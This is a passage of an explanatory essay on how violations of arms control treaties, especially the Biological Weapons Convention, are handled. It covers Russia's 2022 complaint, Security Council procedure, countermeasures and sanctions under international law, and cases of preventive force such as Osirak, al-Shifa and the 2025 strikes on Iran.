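Ukraine and the United States disputed all of this in technical presentations, and Britain submitted its own analysis of Russia's documents. The Trench's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* objects that some of those documents came from laboratories in occupied territory. Russia had obtained the evidence through an unlawful invasion, and nobody else could easily check where it came from.

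Ninety states attended, fewer than half of those entitled to. Besides the two accused, 42 rejected the allegations. Another 12 supported the treaty and its procedures without taking sides, and 25 submitted nothing in writing. Only Russia claimed that anyone had broken the treaty. Eight other states, including China, Iran and Cuba, said only that Russia was entitled to ask or that its questions still needed answers. Lentzos therefore warns against the score of 35 to 7 in press reports, because it suggests that seven other governments endorsed the accusation.

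The meeting could reach a finding only by consensus, which required both the accuser and the accused to agree, so it ended without a finding. Russia and seven other states said in a joint statement that Russia's questions remained unresolved. The United States later said that Russia had circulated a draft of this statement on the first day, before the American and Ukrainian presentation began.

### The Security Council vote of 2 November 2022

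On 24 October Russia took the matter to the Security Council under Article VI of the BWC. A complaint under that article should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. If the Council opens an investigation, all parties to the treaty must cooperate. No state had used Article VI before, and the parties had never agreed how such an investigation should work.

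Russia filled the gap with its own draft resolution, which proposed a commission of the Council's 15 members that would report by 30 November. The commission would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The draft did not specify who would chair it or how it would gather evidence. The supporting file ran to more than 300 pages but contained the same material Russia had already presented in Geneva. The Trench cites an unofficial account that several members asked for a precise mandate and structure, but that Russia did not take up the suggestion.

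The draft needed nine votes and received two, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten non-permanent members abstained. The abstaining members gave differing reasons, which appear in the record of the meeting, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022).

Ireland and Albania found no credible evidence. Mexico thought a first investigation under Article VI was possible in principle, but objected to a 28-day deadline and to Russia acting as "judge and jury". Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any formal investigation. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on when and how the Council should use Article VI. Norway, which had concluded that the documents pointed to legitimate peaceful cooperation, abstained to protect future complaints made in good faith.

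Lentzos concludes that 13 members considered the evidence lacking. The record supports a slightly weaker claim, since India, Kenya and the Emirates did not judge the evidence when they explained their votes. Gabon gave no explanation, though six days earlier it had said that the allegations deserved an investigation. Still, only Russia told the Council on the day of the vote that the United States or Ukraine had violated the treaty. China defended Russia's right to an investigation and complained of unanswered questions, but did not accuse anyone of a violation.

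Russia continued the dispute after the vote, repeating its accusations at BWC meetings in August and December 2023 and submitting a 64-page report by a parliamentary commission. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that the United States responded by calling the process "completed and closed". No institution had the power to close it. The Council had declined to investigate but had not found the accused innocent, so Russia could keep describing its questions as unanswered.

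### Help for victims and investigations of use

A party can ask for help under Article VII, and the others must provide or support assistance if the Security Council decides that a violation of the treaty has exposed that party to danger. Assistance might include vaccines, medical teams or protective equipment, and would reduce what an attacker could gain. UNIDIR describes the article as a show of solidarity that was also meant to deter violations, but stresses that it stops well short of enforcement.

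No party has invoked Article VII. The need for a Council decision is a serious obstacle, because an epidemic would keep spreading while diplomats tried to agree on its cause, and a permanent member could block a decision that blamed it or an ally. But a veto would remove only the duty to help, and other governments could still send vaccines voluntarily.

The best way around the Council is the UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical, biological and toxin weapons. The General Assembly set it up in 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can report an alleged attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts from a roster of government nominees without a Council vote. This restores part of what Britain proposed in 1969. Lentzos describes the mechanism as the only independent international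 instrument for investigating alleged use of biological weapons.

The mechanism covers use but not development or possession, so it could not have examined Russia's complaint about laboratories unless Russia had alleged an attack. It has never investigated a biological attack. Its investigators also need access to the site of an alleged attack. The Trench reports that in March 1988 they could not travel to Halabja, an Iraqi Kurdish town that Iraq had attacked with chemical weapons, even though Iran controlled large parts of the region. In 2013 a UN team reached the suburbs of Damascus and confirmed the use of sarin, a nerve agent, but its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker.

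Norway concluded from the 2022 complaint that the mechanism must stay independent of the veto, and told the Council so. Russia, by contrast, asked the Secretary-General in June 2023 to review the mechanism's principles and procedures, after the General Assembly had rejected its draft resolution on the subject three times. In December 2023, on behalf of a group of allied states, it submitted a paper opposing any new international mechanism that bypassed the Council. Chile, Norway, South Africa and others resisted the proposed revision.

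### The permanent members' veto

Critics say this approach fails against the most powerful violators. The Soviet Union, a permanent member of the Council, committed the largest known breach of the BWC. The United States raised the Sverdlovsk outbreak with Moscow but never took it to the Council. UNIDIR thinks this was probably because the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation. A party that must stay disarmed while the Council does nothing may reasonably feel that the law protects violators better than their victims.

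The 2022 vote does not show how the veto would work in an Article VI case, because Russia's draft received only two of the nine votes it needed and would have failed even if the three permanent members opposed to it had abstained. The Trench notes that the Council's president announced only that the text had failed to obtain the required number of votes, and infers that the Council treated the draft as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. That inference is doubtful, because the announcement would have been accurate whether or not the veto applied.

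Permanent members have claimed since 1945 that they can veto a decision to investigate, because an investigation may start a chain of events that ends in enforcement. In 1959 the Council sent a fact-finding group to Laos over Soviet opposition by treating the decision as procedural, but it has not done so routinely. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on Council decisions about settling it peacefully. Permanent members have largely ignored that rule, and in 2022 both Russia and the United States voted on Russia's complaint against the United States.

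Supporters of an institutional response reply that a violator can face consequences even if the Council does not act. States can compare evidence and publish their findings without its permission, as Britain did with its analysis in 2022. According to The Trench, repeated statements by UN disarmament officials also carried great weight with Council members. But those officials could say only that they knew of no weapons programme. They had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to look for one, and Russia mocked them for it.

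The General Assembly offers another route, since no state has a veto there. Since April 2022 it has met to debate every veto cast in the Council, so a permanent member that blocked a BWC investigation would face criticism from the whole UN membership. The Assembly can also create investigative bodies, as it did in December 2016 when it set up an office to collect evidence of crimes in Syria while the Council was deadlocked. But it cannot force a country to admit inspectors, and it may prefer to avoid taking sides. Its annual resolution on the BWC in 2023 noted Russia's complaint and the failure of the draft resolution without judging the accusation.

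The public record may be the most useful of these substitutes. The 1997 meeting left little more than a procedural report and a follow-up letter. The 2022 meeting was also private, but governments could publish their statements, and more than 70 working papers are publicly available. They show that only Russia alleged a violation. A government considering a false complaint now knows that it might be similarly isolated, although isolation did not stop Russia from repeating its own.

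Most states that took a position in 2022 rejected an accusation they thought baseless. Supporting a well-founded accusation against a powerful state would be harder, especially for governments that depend on it for trade or protection. Even in 2022, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and several of their neighbours attended the meeting but submitted nothing.

The Trench proposes replacing consensus at consultative meetings with a qualified majority, so that neither the accuser nor the accused could block a conclusion. It would also bar complaints to the Council that rely only on evidence a formal meeting has already found insufficient. These changes would make it easier to dismiss weak complaints and to record broad support for strong ones. But a majority vote would still be a judgment by governments, and the losing side could reject it. Russia, Iran and China have rejected even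 the findings of the OPCW's investigators in Syria, who had a treaty mandate and technical expertise that no BWC body has.

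## The view that parties should use limited countermeasures and sanctions

Suppose a government is convinced that its neighbour is making anthrax weapons. Supporters of limited countermeasures think it should keep observing the Biological Weapons Convention but withhold something else the neighbour wants, such as loans, machine tools or airline landing rights, until the neighbour destroys the weapons. They see this as a middle course between suspending the convention to start a weapons programme and staying disarmed in the hope that the Security Council acts.

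Sanctions and limited countermeasures fall mainly on the violator, whereas a state that revived its own weapons programme would also frighten every other state within range. They are also easier to adjust. A government with weak evidence can recall its ambassador, then stop flights or freeze assets if the evidence improves. It can do all of this without a Security Council vote. Even a government that could not credibly threaten to build biological weapons could close its airports to a violator's planes.

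The weakness of this approach is that some states have far more to withhold than others. A country with a large economy can hurt a small one on weak evidence, while a small country may have nothing to withhold that would hurt a large violator. The International Law Commission (2001) acknowledged that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. In its articles on state responsibility, it tried to limit the abuse while keeping countermeasures available.

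### Who may take countermeasures

The Commission finished the articles in 2001, after about 45 years with state responsibility on its agenda. That December, the General Assembly annexed the text, the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), to a resolution, but governments have never turned it into a treaty. The rules therefore rest mainly on custom, as *State Responsibility* explains. Courts often cite the articles as a statement of that custom, though lawyers still dispute parts of them.

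Only an injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures, and Article 42 defines which states are injured. When one party breaches a treaty between two countries, the other is injured. Under a treaty with many parties, a state is injured if the breach specially affects it, as when illegal pollution of the high seas reaches one country's beaches. All the parties are injured if the breach radically changes the position of every one of them. The Commission took this last test from the rule on suspending disarmament treaties, and again gave a disarmament treaty as an example.

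If the BWC meets that test, any of its nearly 190 parties could take countermeasures against a country on another continent that secretly makes germ weapons. The doubt about suspension applies here too, because one country's germ weapons may not change every party's position. The Commission also wanted to keep the category narrow. *Countermeasures to Ensure Compliance with Nuclear Non-Proliferation Obligations*, a chapter by the chairman of an International Law Association committee on nuclear weapons, argues that countermeasures are a permissible and possibly necessary way to enforce the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But it quotes the lawyer Sahib Singh, who wrote about Iran in 2012 that this part of Article 42 expressed "a rather novel legal position".

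A state may suspend a treaty only over a material breach, but it may take countermeasures over smaller violations, because any breach makes the violator legally responsible. A party that refused to take part in consultations, for example, could face a modest countermeasure even if its refusal did not justify suspending the treaty.

Article 48 gives a weaker right to states that are not injured themselves. If the duty protects the collective interest of a group of states, any state in the group can demand that the violator stop, promise not to repeat the violation and compensate the victims. The article does not entitle that state to take countermeasures.

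### Limits on the response

Article 49 permits countermeasures only to make the violator stop and repair any damage, not to punish it. The injured state may suspend only obligations it owes the violator, and only temporarily. As far as possible, it must choose reversible measures, such as freezing a bank account. The Commission accepted that some effects are permanent, and gave the example of suspending a duty to notify, since notice is useless once the event has taken place.

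The injured state may suspend a different kind of obligation from the one the violator breached. The Commission decided against requiring the same kind because the injured state may have no comparable obligation to suspend, and because states should never suspend some obligations, such as those protecting human rights. A countermeasure closely related to the breach is still easier to defend as proportionate.

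Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention would find it hard to choose a countermeasure related to the breach, since the treaty gives them no inspections or legally required data exchanges to withhold. The closest option is to withhold the help promised in Article X, under which parties help one another obtain equipment, materials and knowledge for the peaceful use of biology. A party could refuse to sell fermenters to a violator and defend the refusal as a countermeasure, though it might not need that defence, because Article III already forbids it to help anyone make biological weapons. Most of the pressure on a violator would have to come from outside the treaty.

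Article 51 requires the response to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the violation and the rights at stake. Judges do not require the response to match the violation exactly. In 1978 France prevented the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast. The United States ordered Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles. The arbitrators accepted the American response although it was more severe, partly because the dispute raised a principle that mattered to American aviation policy in many other countries.

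The International Court of Justice was stricter with Czechoslovakia, which diverted the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The court agreed in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

A secret anthrax programme would be grave enough to justify severe measures even before it hurt anyone. But countermeasures must still respect human rights, which rules out a blockade of food or medicine, and they can never include force.

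Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the violator to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. Article 52 lets it take urgent measures without the announcement, for instance to freeze money that the violator could move within hours. The injured state must suspend its countermeasures if the violation has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, as long as the violator cooperates in good faith. The Security Council is not such a body, so a complaint to the Council under the BWC would not require any state to suspend countermeasures.

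A state taking countermeasures must still respect the violator's diplomats and embassies and keep using any dispute settlement procedure that binds them both. A BWC party therefore probably could not boycott consultations as a countermeasure. Under Article 53, the state must end its countermeasures as soon as the violator has stopped the violation and made reparation for the damage.

### Acting on behalf of others

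The Commission did not decide whether uninjured states may take countermeasures to help a victim or protect a common interest. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", and the Commission chose that phrase so that it would not prejudge the answer.

Governments had already done this several times. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States suspended landing rights for the Polish and Soviet airlines, and several European countries suspended them for the Polish airline. These governments ignored the suspension procedures in their aviation treaties. During the Kosovo crisis of 1998, Britain planned to give Yugoslavia the required year's notice before ending flights. It then stopped them at once, saying that President Milosevic had forfeited the right to insist on notice.

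Other governments did not claim a right to take countermeasures. When the Netherlands suspended an aid treaty with Suriname in 1982 over a crackdown on the opposition, it argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The Commission concluded in 2001 that the practice was sparse, came from a limited number of states and had not produced a clearly recognised right.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their partners blocked about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves, although they were not under attack themselves. International law normally protects a central bank's assets, and some lawyers justify the freeze as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. Most of the governments involved have been slow to commit to that justification.

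If a secret germ weapons programme injures every party to the BWC, they may all take countermeasures as injured states. If it injures only a threatened neighbour, the other parties may have to limit themselves to retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts. The neighbour could then be left to take countermeasures alone, even if it had little to withhold from the violator.

### Whether a treaty's own procedure takes priority

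Joaquín Alcaide Fernández's bibliography *Countermeasures* identifies two main controversies besides the use of force: whether uninjured states have a right to respond, and how countermeasures relate to procedures for settling disputes. Article 55 partly answers the second by providing that special rules prevail over the general ones. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, need its authorisation before suspending trade concessions in response to another member's breach of WTO rules.

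A treaty's procedure for handling violations excludes countermeasures only if the two conflict or the treaty shows an intention to exclude other responses. Under the BWC, a party "may" complain to the Security Council, but nothing in the text makes this the only remedy, so countermeasures probably remain available.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fuller procedure. Its members can restrict a violator's rights and recommend collective measures, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. A violator could argue that other members must use that procedure before acting on their own, though the convention does not clearly require this.

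### The risk of acting on a wrong accusation

The hardest condition to meet without inspectors is that the violation must really have happened. An honest and reasonable belief that it did is not enough. According to the International Law Commission, a state that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril" and is itself responsible for breaking the law if it has misjudged the facts. The arbitrators in the Pan Am dispute had remarked that each state establishes its legal situation for itself, but the Commission said this would not have protected the United States if France had kept to the agreement.

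Suppose state A suspends an aviation treaty with state B because satellite photographs seem to show a germ weapons plant in B, and the plant turns out to make veterinary vaccine. A has broken the aviation treaty and owes B compensation for its airline's losses. B is now the injured state and can take countermeasures of its own. If A had instead cancelled voluntary aid, it would owe B nothing.

With inspectors, A might have discovered its mistake before it acted. The BWC has none, so A may never find out whether it was right, and B may never be able to prove its innocence. There may also be no court with jurisdiction, in which case A is unlikely to have to pay compensation. But A could not prove that it acted lawfully either, and other governments would have good reason not to join in. A state with uncertain evidence therefore does better to begin with retorsion, and then choose countermeasures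 that it can stop quickly and could afford to compensate for.

### The New START countermeasures of 2023

The best-documented use of countermeasures in arms control did not carry this risk, because Russia had announced that it would stop meeting its obligations. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could check the other's numbers through inspections, data and notifications. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022, and on 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty.

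Johnson points out in *Sealing Pandora's Box* that New START allowed withdrawal but had no provision for suspension. To justify its suspension, Russia relied partly on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which concerns fundamental changes of circumstances. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and Russia's conduct a continuing violation. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains the US response.

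| What the United States withheld | What Russia had done | Did the United States owe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, from 30 March 2023 | Failed to supply its own data, due the same day | Yes |
| Notifications, such as changes in the status or location of missiles and launchers, from 1 June | Stopped sending its notifications on 28 February | Yes |
| Visas for Russian inspectors and clearance for their aircraft, from 1 June | Refused American inspections since August 2022 | Yes |
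| Telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, from 1 June | Refused to meet to agree how many launches to cover | No, because the treaty required an exchange only on an agreed number of launches |

The last measure was therefore closer to retorsion. The US Department of State in effect conceded this when it noted that the treaty did not require the United States to provide telemetry unilaterally. The other three measures needed a legal excuse, and the United States claimed to have met each condition for countermeasures. It said it wanted to bring Russia back into compliance. It had notified Russia in advance and offered to reverse the measures if Russia resumed implementation. Since June 2022, it had repeatedly said it was ready to receive Russian inspectors.

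The claim that these measures were proportionate is convincing. Each one matched something Russia had already stopped doing, and the United States kept to the limits on warheads, missiles and bombers. It continued to announce missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements of 1988 and 1989. In May 2023 it also published its overall totals, a small part of the data it had withheld from Russia.

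The countermeasures were only partly reversible. Washington could issue new visas and resume its notifications at any time, but Russia would have little use for a notification that arrived a year after a missile had moved. The Commission had this kind of loss in mind when it required reversibility only as far as possible.

The United States' legal position was also safer than it would be in most disputes. If Russia's suspension was invalid, Russia was in breach and the United States could respond. If the suspension was valid, it probably released both governments from their treaty obligations to each other, so the United States no longer owed Russia the data. A government that accuses a BWC party of secretly making weapons has no such protection if the accusation is wrong.

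The United States could have suspended the whole treaty, since Russia's refusal to allow inspections was arguably a material breach. By using countermeasures instead, it could keep insisting that the treaty's limits bound Russia. But, as Johnson observes, neither side could any longer use the treaty's verification provisions to check compliance. In its report on 2024, the State Department could say only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year.

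New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in February 2021. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Russia had not resumed inspections or data exchanges. In September 2025, Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement, and when the treaty expired he called for a new, modernised treaty. Höller reported that Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would uphold the old limits if the United States did the same.

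Expiry also ended the countermeasures, because the United States no longer owed Russia any data or inspections that it could withhold. In his 2025 article, Johnson had urged Washington to keep observing the limits after expiry, publish its totals and give notice of missile launches. He thought it should continue even if Russia exceeded the limits, unless Russia gained a significant military advantage. These policies would be voluntary, so the United States could drop them without legal justification.

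If a treaty has a fixed end date, a violator can outlast the countermeasures. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, so a party could keep up its countermeasures for as long as the violation lasted.

### American sanctions over chemical and biological weapons

Governments usually respond to chemical or biological weapons with what they call sanctions, a loose term that also covers measures ordered by the Security Council.

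The main American law is the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991. It applies when the executive branch receives "persuasive information" of a "substantial possibility" that a foreign government has used chemical or biological weapons or made substantial preparations to use them. The President then has 60 days to determine whether that government has used such weapons in violation of international law or used lethal ones against its own people. He must consider, among other things, the physical evidence, witness accounts and whether the accused government would admit UN investigators.

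A finding of use triggers a first round of sanctions. The United States must end most foreign aid, arms sales and government credit, and stop exporting technology sensitive to national security. The accused government then has three months to stop using the weapons, give reliable assurances that it will not use them again, and accept inspections or another reliable check. If it does not, the President must impose at least three further measures from a list that includes limits on bank loans, trade, diplomatic relations and landing rights. The President can waive sanctions for national security reasons.

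A secret stockpile does not trigger these sanctions unless the government has used the weapons, so they would not have applied to the Soviet programme. All publicly known findings under the Act, including those against Syria in 2013 and North Korea in 2018, concern chemical weapons.

*Salisbury.* In March 2018 a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. The United States expelled 60 Russian officials in March and made its finding under the Act in August, well after the 60 days had passed. The first round of sanctions took effect later that month, with waivers for foreign aid and some exports, including those for space cooperation and civil aviation safety. The second round was due in November but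 came only in August 2019. It restricted American banks' lending to the Russian state and their purchases of its new foreign-currency bonds, tightened export controls and committed the United States to oppose development-bank loans to Russia.

The published evidence came mainly from Britain. The OPCW confirmed the British identification of the poison but did not say who had used it. Britain released some of its intelligence. In September 2018 it charged two men it identified as Russian military intelligence officers and published images of their journey to Salisbury. A public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia has always denied involvement.

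The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia in August 2020. A German military laboratory identified a Novichok agent. Laboratories in France and Sweden confirmed the finding, as did the OPCW in October, but the tests did not show who had poisoned him. That December the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used telephone and travel records to identify a team of Russian security officers who had followed Navalny. In March 2021 the United States attributed the attack to the Russian security service without publishing the supporting intelligence. A second round of sanctions followed in August and included a halt to new permits for importing Russian firearms and ammunition.

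In May 2025 the State Department announced that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the Rapid Support Forces. US sanctions took effect in June, mainly restricting American exports to Sudan and its access to US government credit. The US government did not say which agent the army had used, or where, and published no samples or test results. The *New York Times* had reported in January, citing American officials, that the army had used chemical weapons at least twice and that the agent appeared to be chlorine. Sudan denied the charge and appointed a committee to investigate it. The OPCW had not confirmed the allegation when the sanctions began.

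Another American law penalizes people and companies that help a government break an arms control agreement. Under a 2016 provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the Treasury must name any that "credible information" links to a violation, and federal agencies must then refuse them contracts. The President can waive the ban to protect intelligence sources. The law also exempts any country that cooperates closely with American intelligence, even if that country has violated an agreement.

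### Which measures needed a legal excuse

Much of this was retorsion, including the expulsions and the cuts in any aid, arms sales and credit that the United States had not promised to provide. A government can also usually choose its own contractors, although some trade agreements open public purchasing to foreign firms.

Some governments regard economic pressure by a single state as inherently unlawful because it interferes in another country's affairs. In a case brought by Nicaragua, however, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the American trade embargo did not violate the customary rule against intervention, though it did breach a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. A measure that counts as retorsion against one country may therefore need a legal justification against another if a treaty prohibits it.

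Trade restrictions on Russia came closer to breaking an obligation, because Russia belongs to the WTO, whose rules generally prohibit bans on imports and exports. Those rules have an exception for essential security interests, including the arms trade, and the United States maintains that each member may decide for itself when it applies. A WTO panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine. If the exception covers the American measures, the United States needs no other justification for them. Otherwise it would have to defend them as countermeasures, and Russia would reply that WTO rules require authorisation first.

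Suspending landing rights that an aviation treaty guarantees would clearly require an excuse, but neither the Salisbury nor the Navalny sanctions went that far.

Sudan was not a WTO member when the United States imposed its sanctions, so the export restrictions were probably retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. The United States may therefore have broken no obligation even if its accusation was wrong. Sudan's case had the least published evidence of any, and the United States also had the least need to prove its accusation there.

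The rules for ending these sanctions could still cause a legal problem. Under the 1991 Act, sanctions normally last at least 12 months, and the President can lift them only after certifying that the government has met several conditions, including compensating the victims. The 2016 ban on contracts can continue until an annual report clears the country, unless the person or company stops the activity sooner. A government can continue retorsion for as long as it likes. But if any of these measures were lawful only as a countermeasure, the United States would have to end it as soon as the violator had complied and made good the damage, using a waiver if the 12 months had not passed.

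## The view that force is justified against dangerous programmes

Supporters of force think a state that believes its neighbour is close to building a nuclear bomb should be free to destroy the programme by bombing or sabotage. Sanctions may come too late to stop the neighbour. The second round of American sanctions over the Salisbury poisoning came 17 months after the attack. Once the neighbour has the bomb, it can threaten to use it against anyone who tries to take it away.

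The case for force is strongest against weapons that could cripple a country in a single attack, because a country that has to wait for the first attack may be unable to respond. Finished weapons are also easier to hide than the reactor or factory that produces them. International institutions may be of little help. A veto can paralyse the Security Council, and Sur considered the International Court of Justice too slow and complex for breaches that immediately threaten a state's security.

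The argument for force applies less well to germ weapons than to nuclear ones. Germ weapons could kill on a large scale with little warning, but a production plant the size of a garage is hard to find without inspectors, and bombing it might release the agent.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. The two exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

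Breaching an arms control treaty, for example by secretly building a banned weapon, is not in itself an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country did not amount to an armed attack. A state that does face an armed attack may defend itself whether or not the attacker is party to any treaty. A breach may still be evidence of hostile plans.

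A government also cannot defend an air strike as a countermeasure. The International Law Commission noted that lawyers once used "reprisals" for both forcible and peaceful responses to a wrong, but Article 50 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) forbids countermeasures that violate the UN Charter's ban on force.

This rule covers some sabotage too. Most lawyers who have studied Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, regard it as a use of force because it destroyed equipment. Malware that only copied files or slowed a computer would probably not count as force, and an injured state might be able to justify it as a countermeasure.

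The Security Council has more freedom than individual states. It can authorise force against a "threat to the peace" without waiting for an attack, and its members declared in January 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat. It has imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programmes, but has never expressly authorised a military strike solely to stop a weapons programme. Whether its earlier resolutions on Iraq authorised the invasion of 2003 is still disputed.

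### How close an attack must be

Most governments that want to destroy a weapons programme claim self-defence, and that claim depends on whether they may act before an attack begins.

The usual starting point is a raid in December 1837, when a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels. In a note of 24 April 1841, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the principle and maintained that the raid had met it. *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter on the dispute, reports that contemporaries were divided, often along national lines, and quotes a later historian who thought the raid "hardly met" Webster's requirements.

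Some lawyers think the Charter replaced Webster's test with a stricter one, because Article 51 mentions only an attack that "occurs". Others think the article preserved an older right to stop an imminent attack. IFAIR's *The Iran Strikes and the Limits of Self-Defense* reads the Nicaragua judgment as allowing this in limited circumstances, but the court expressed no view on the issue because the parties had not raised it. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted the right to stop an imminent attack but rejected preventive force against a more distant danger. It said a government with good evidence of such a danger should take that evidence to the Security Council.

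The United States argued in its National Security Strategy of 2002 that the concept of imminence should be adapted to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. On one version of this argument, a threat is imminent when the defender is about to lose its last good chance to stop it, even if the attack may be years away. This standard would cover many weapons programmes. It would also leave much of the decision to the government that feels threatened, which has to predict both what its enemy will do and whether a better opportunity will come.

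### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, claimed self-defence under Article 51. Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and had refused to sign an armistice since 1948. It had also turned down its supplier's offer of lower-grade fuel and insisted on uranium enriched to 93%, which could be used in a bomb. Blum said Iraq would soon have 36 kg of this uranium, enough for one bomb, and that the reactor could also produce plutonium for about one bomb a year.

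Blum explained the timing by saying that the reactor was due to start within weeks and that bombing it after that could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. He presented this as the last chance to strike without that risk, although by his own estimate Iraq would not have been able to build nuclear weapons until the mid-1980s.

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its reactors were under inspection. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defended the inspections at the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981). In January, his inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material. To make much plutonium, Iraq would have had to surround the reactor core with uranium, and an inspector would have seen the uranium.

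Blum replied that inspectors came only three or four times a year, usually with notice, and could examine only what Iraq declared. Iraq had also kept them out in November 1980, early in its war with Iran. Eklund could vouch for what Iraq had done with its declared material so far, but Israel worried about what Iraq would do later. More frequent inspections would have reduced that worry but not removed it.

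Blum also dismissed the *Caroline* test as absurd for a state threatened with nuclear destruction. The Security Council did not accept his defence. In *Resolution 487 (1981)*, adopted unanimously on 19 June, it condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and considered Iraq entitled to redress. It also called on Israel, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to put its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, but it imposed no sanctions.

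The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, but she also quoted President Reagan's remark that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". An earlier UN Security Council record shows that Ireland was troubled by Israel's claim that it had a right to carry out such a strike again. In November the UN General Assembly went further than the Council and called the strike an "act of aggression" in *Resolution 36/27*.

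Resolution 487 is a weaker precedent on self-defence than it appears, because the Council did not explain why Israel's claim failed. Lawyers who reject all anticipatory self-defence can cite it, and so can those who would allow a strike against an imminent attack but think Israel struck too early.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Sur counted this among the serious deficiencies in the treaty's safeguards, and the discovery gave some support to Israel's distrust of those safeguards. But much of the secret programme came after Israel's strike. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian scholar who used Iraqi sources, later concluded that the attack had turned a hesitant effort into a determined and hidden one.

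### The American strike on al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Officials said the factory had links to Osama bin Laden and was involved in making the nerve agent VX. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that a CIA agent had collected near the factory. They said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX.

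The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence under Article 51, in response to the embassy bombings and to prevent more attacks. Unlike Israel in 1981, it could point to an attack that had already happened, but the factory's connection to that attack was the weak point in its case. Sudan did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 1999, so it would not have breached that treaty even if the allegation had been true.

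Britain and Israel supported the strike, while Russia and the Arab League condemned it. Sudan asked the Council to send a fact-finding mission. The United States saw no need for a mission, and the Council did not send one.

The American account soon weakened. Officials first said that the factory made no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main producers of medicine and had a UN-approved contract to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq. They also seem not to have known that a Sudanese businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory a few months earlier. The US government froze his bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 after he sued. A chemist working for Idris tested samples from the site and found no EMPTA. Senior Clinton administration officials continued to defend the decision, but the United States never released its own sample for independent testing.

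Inspectors might have settled much of this if they had visited before the strike. Afterwards, the ruins were harder to examine, and the government with the best evidence had little reason to share it. Of the three cases, al-Shifa most resembles a suspected breach of the BWC, because the target was a working medicine factory in a country without inspectors.

### The strikes on Iran

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear facilities, scientists, military sites and leaders the next day, and on 21 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, according to a chronology by Just Security. Inspectors had last located 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% at Iran's nuclear sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the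 IAEA's estimate that this could supply up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

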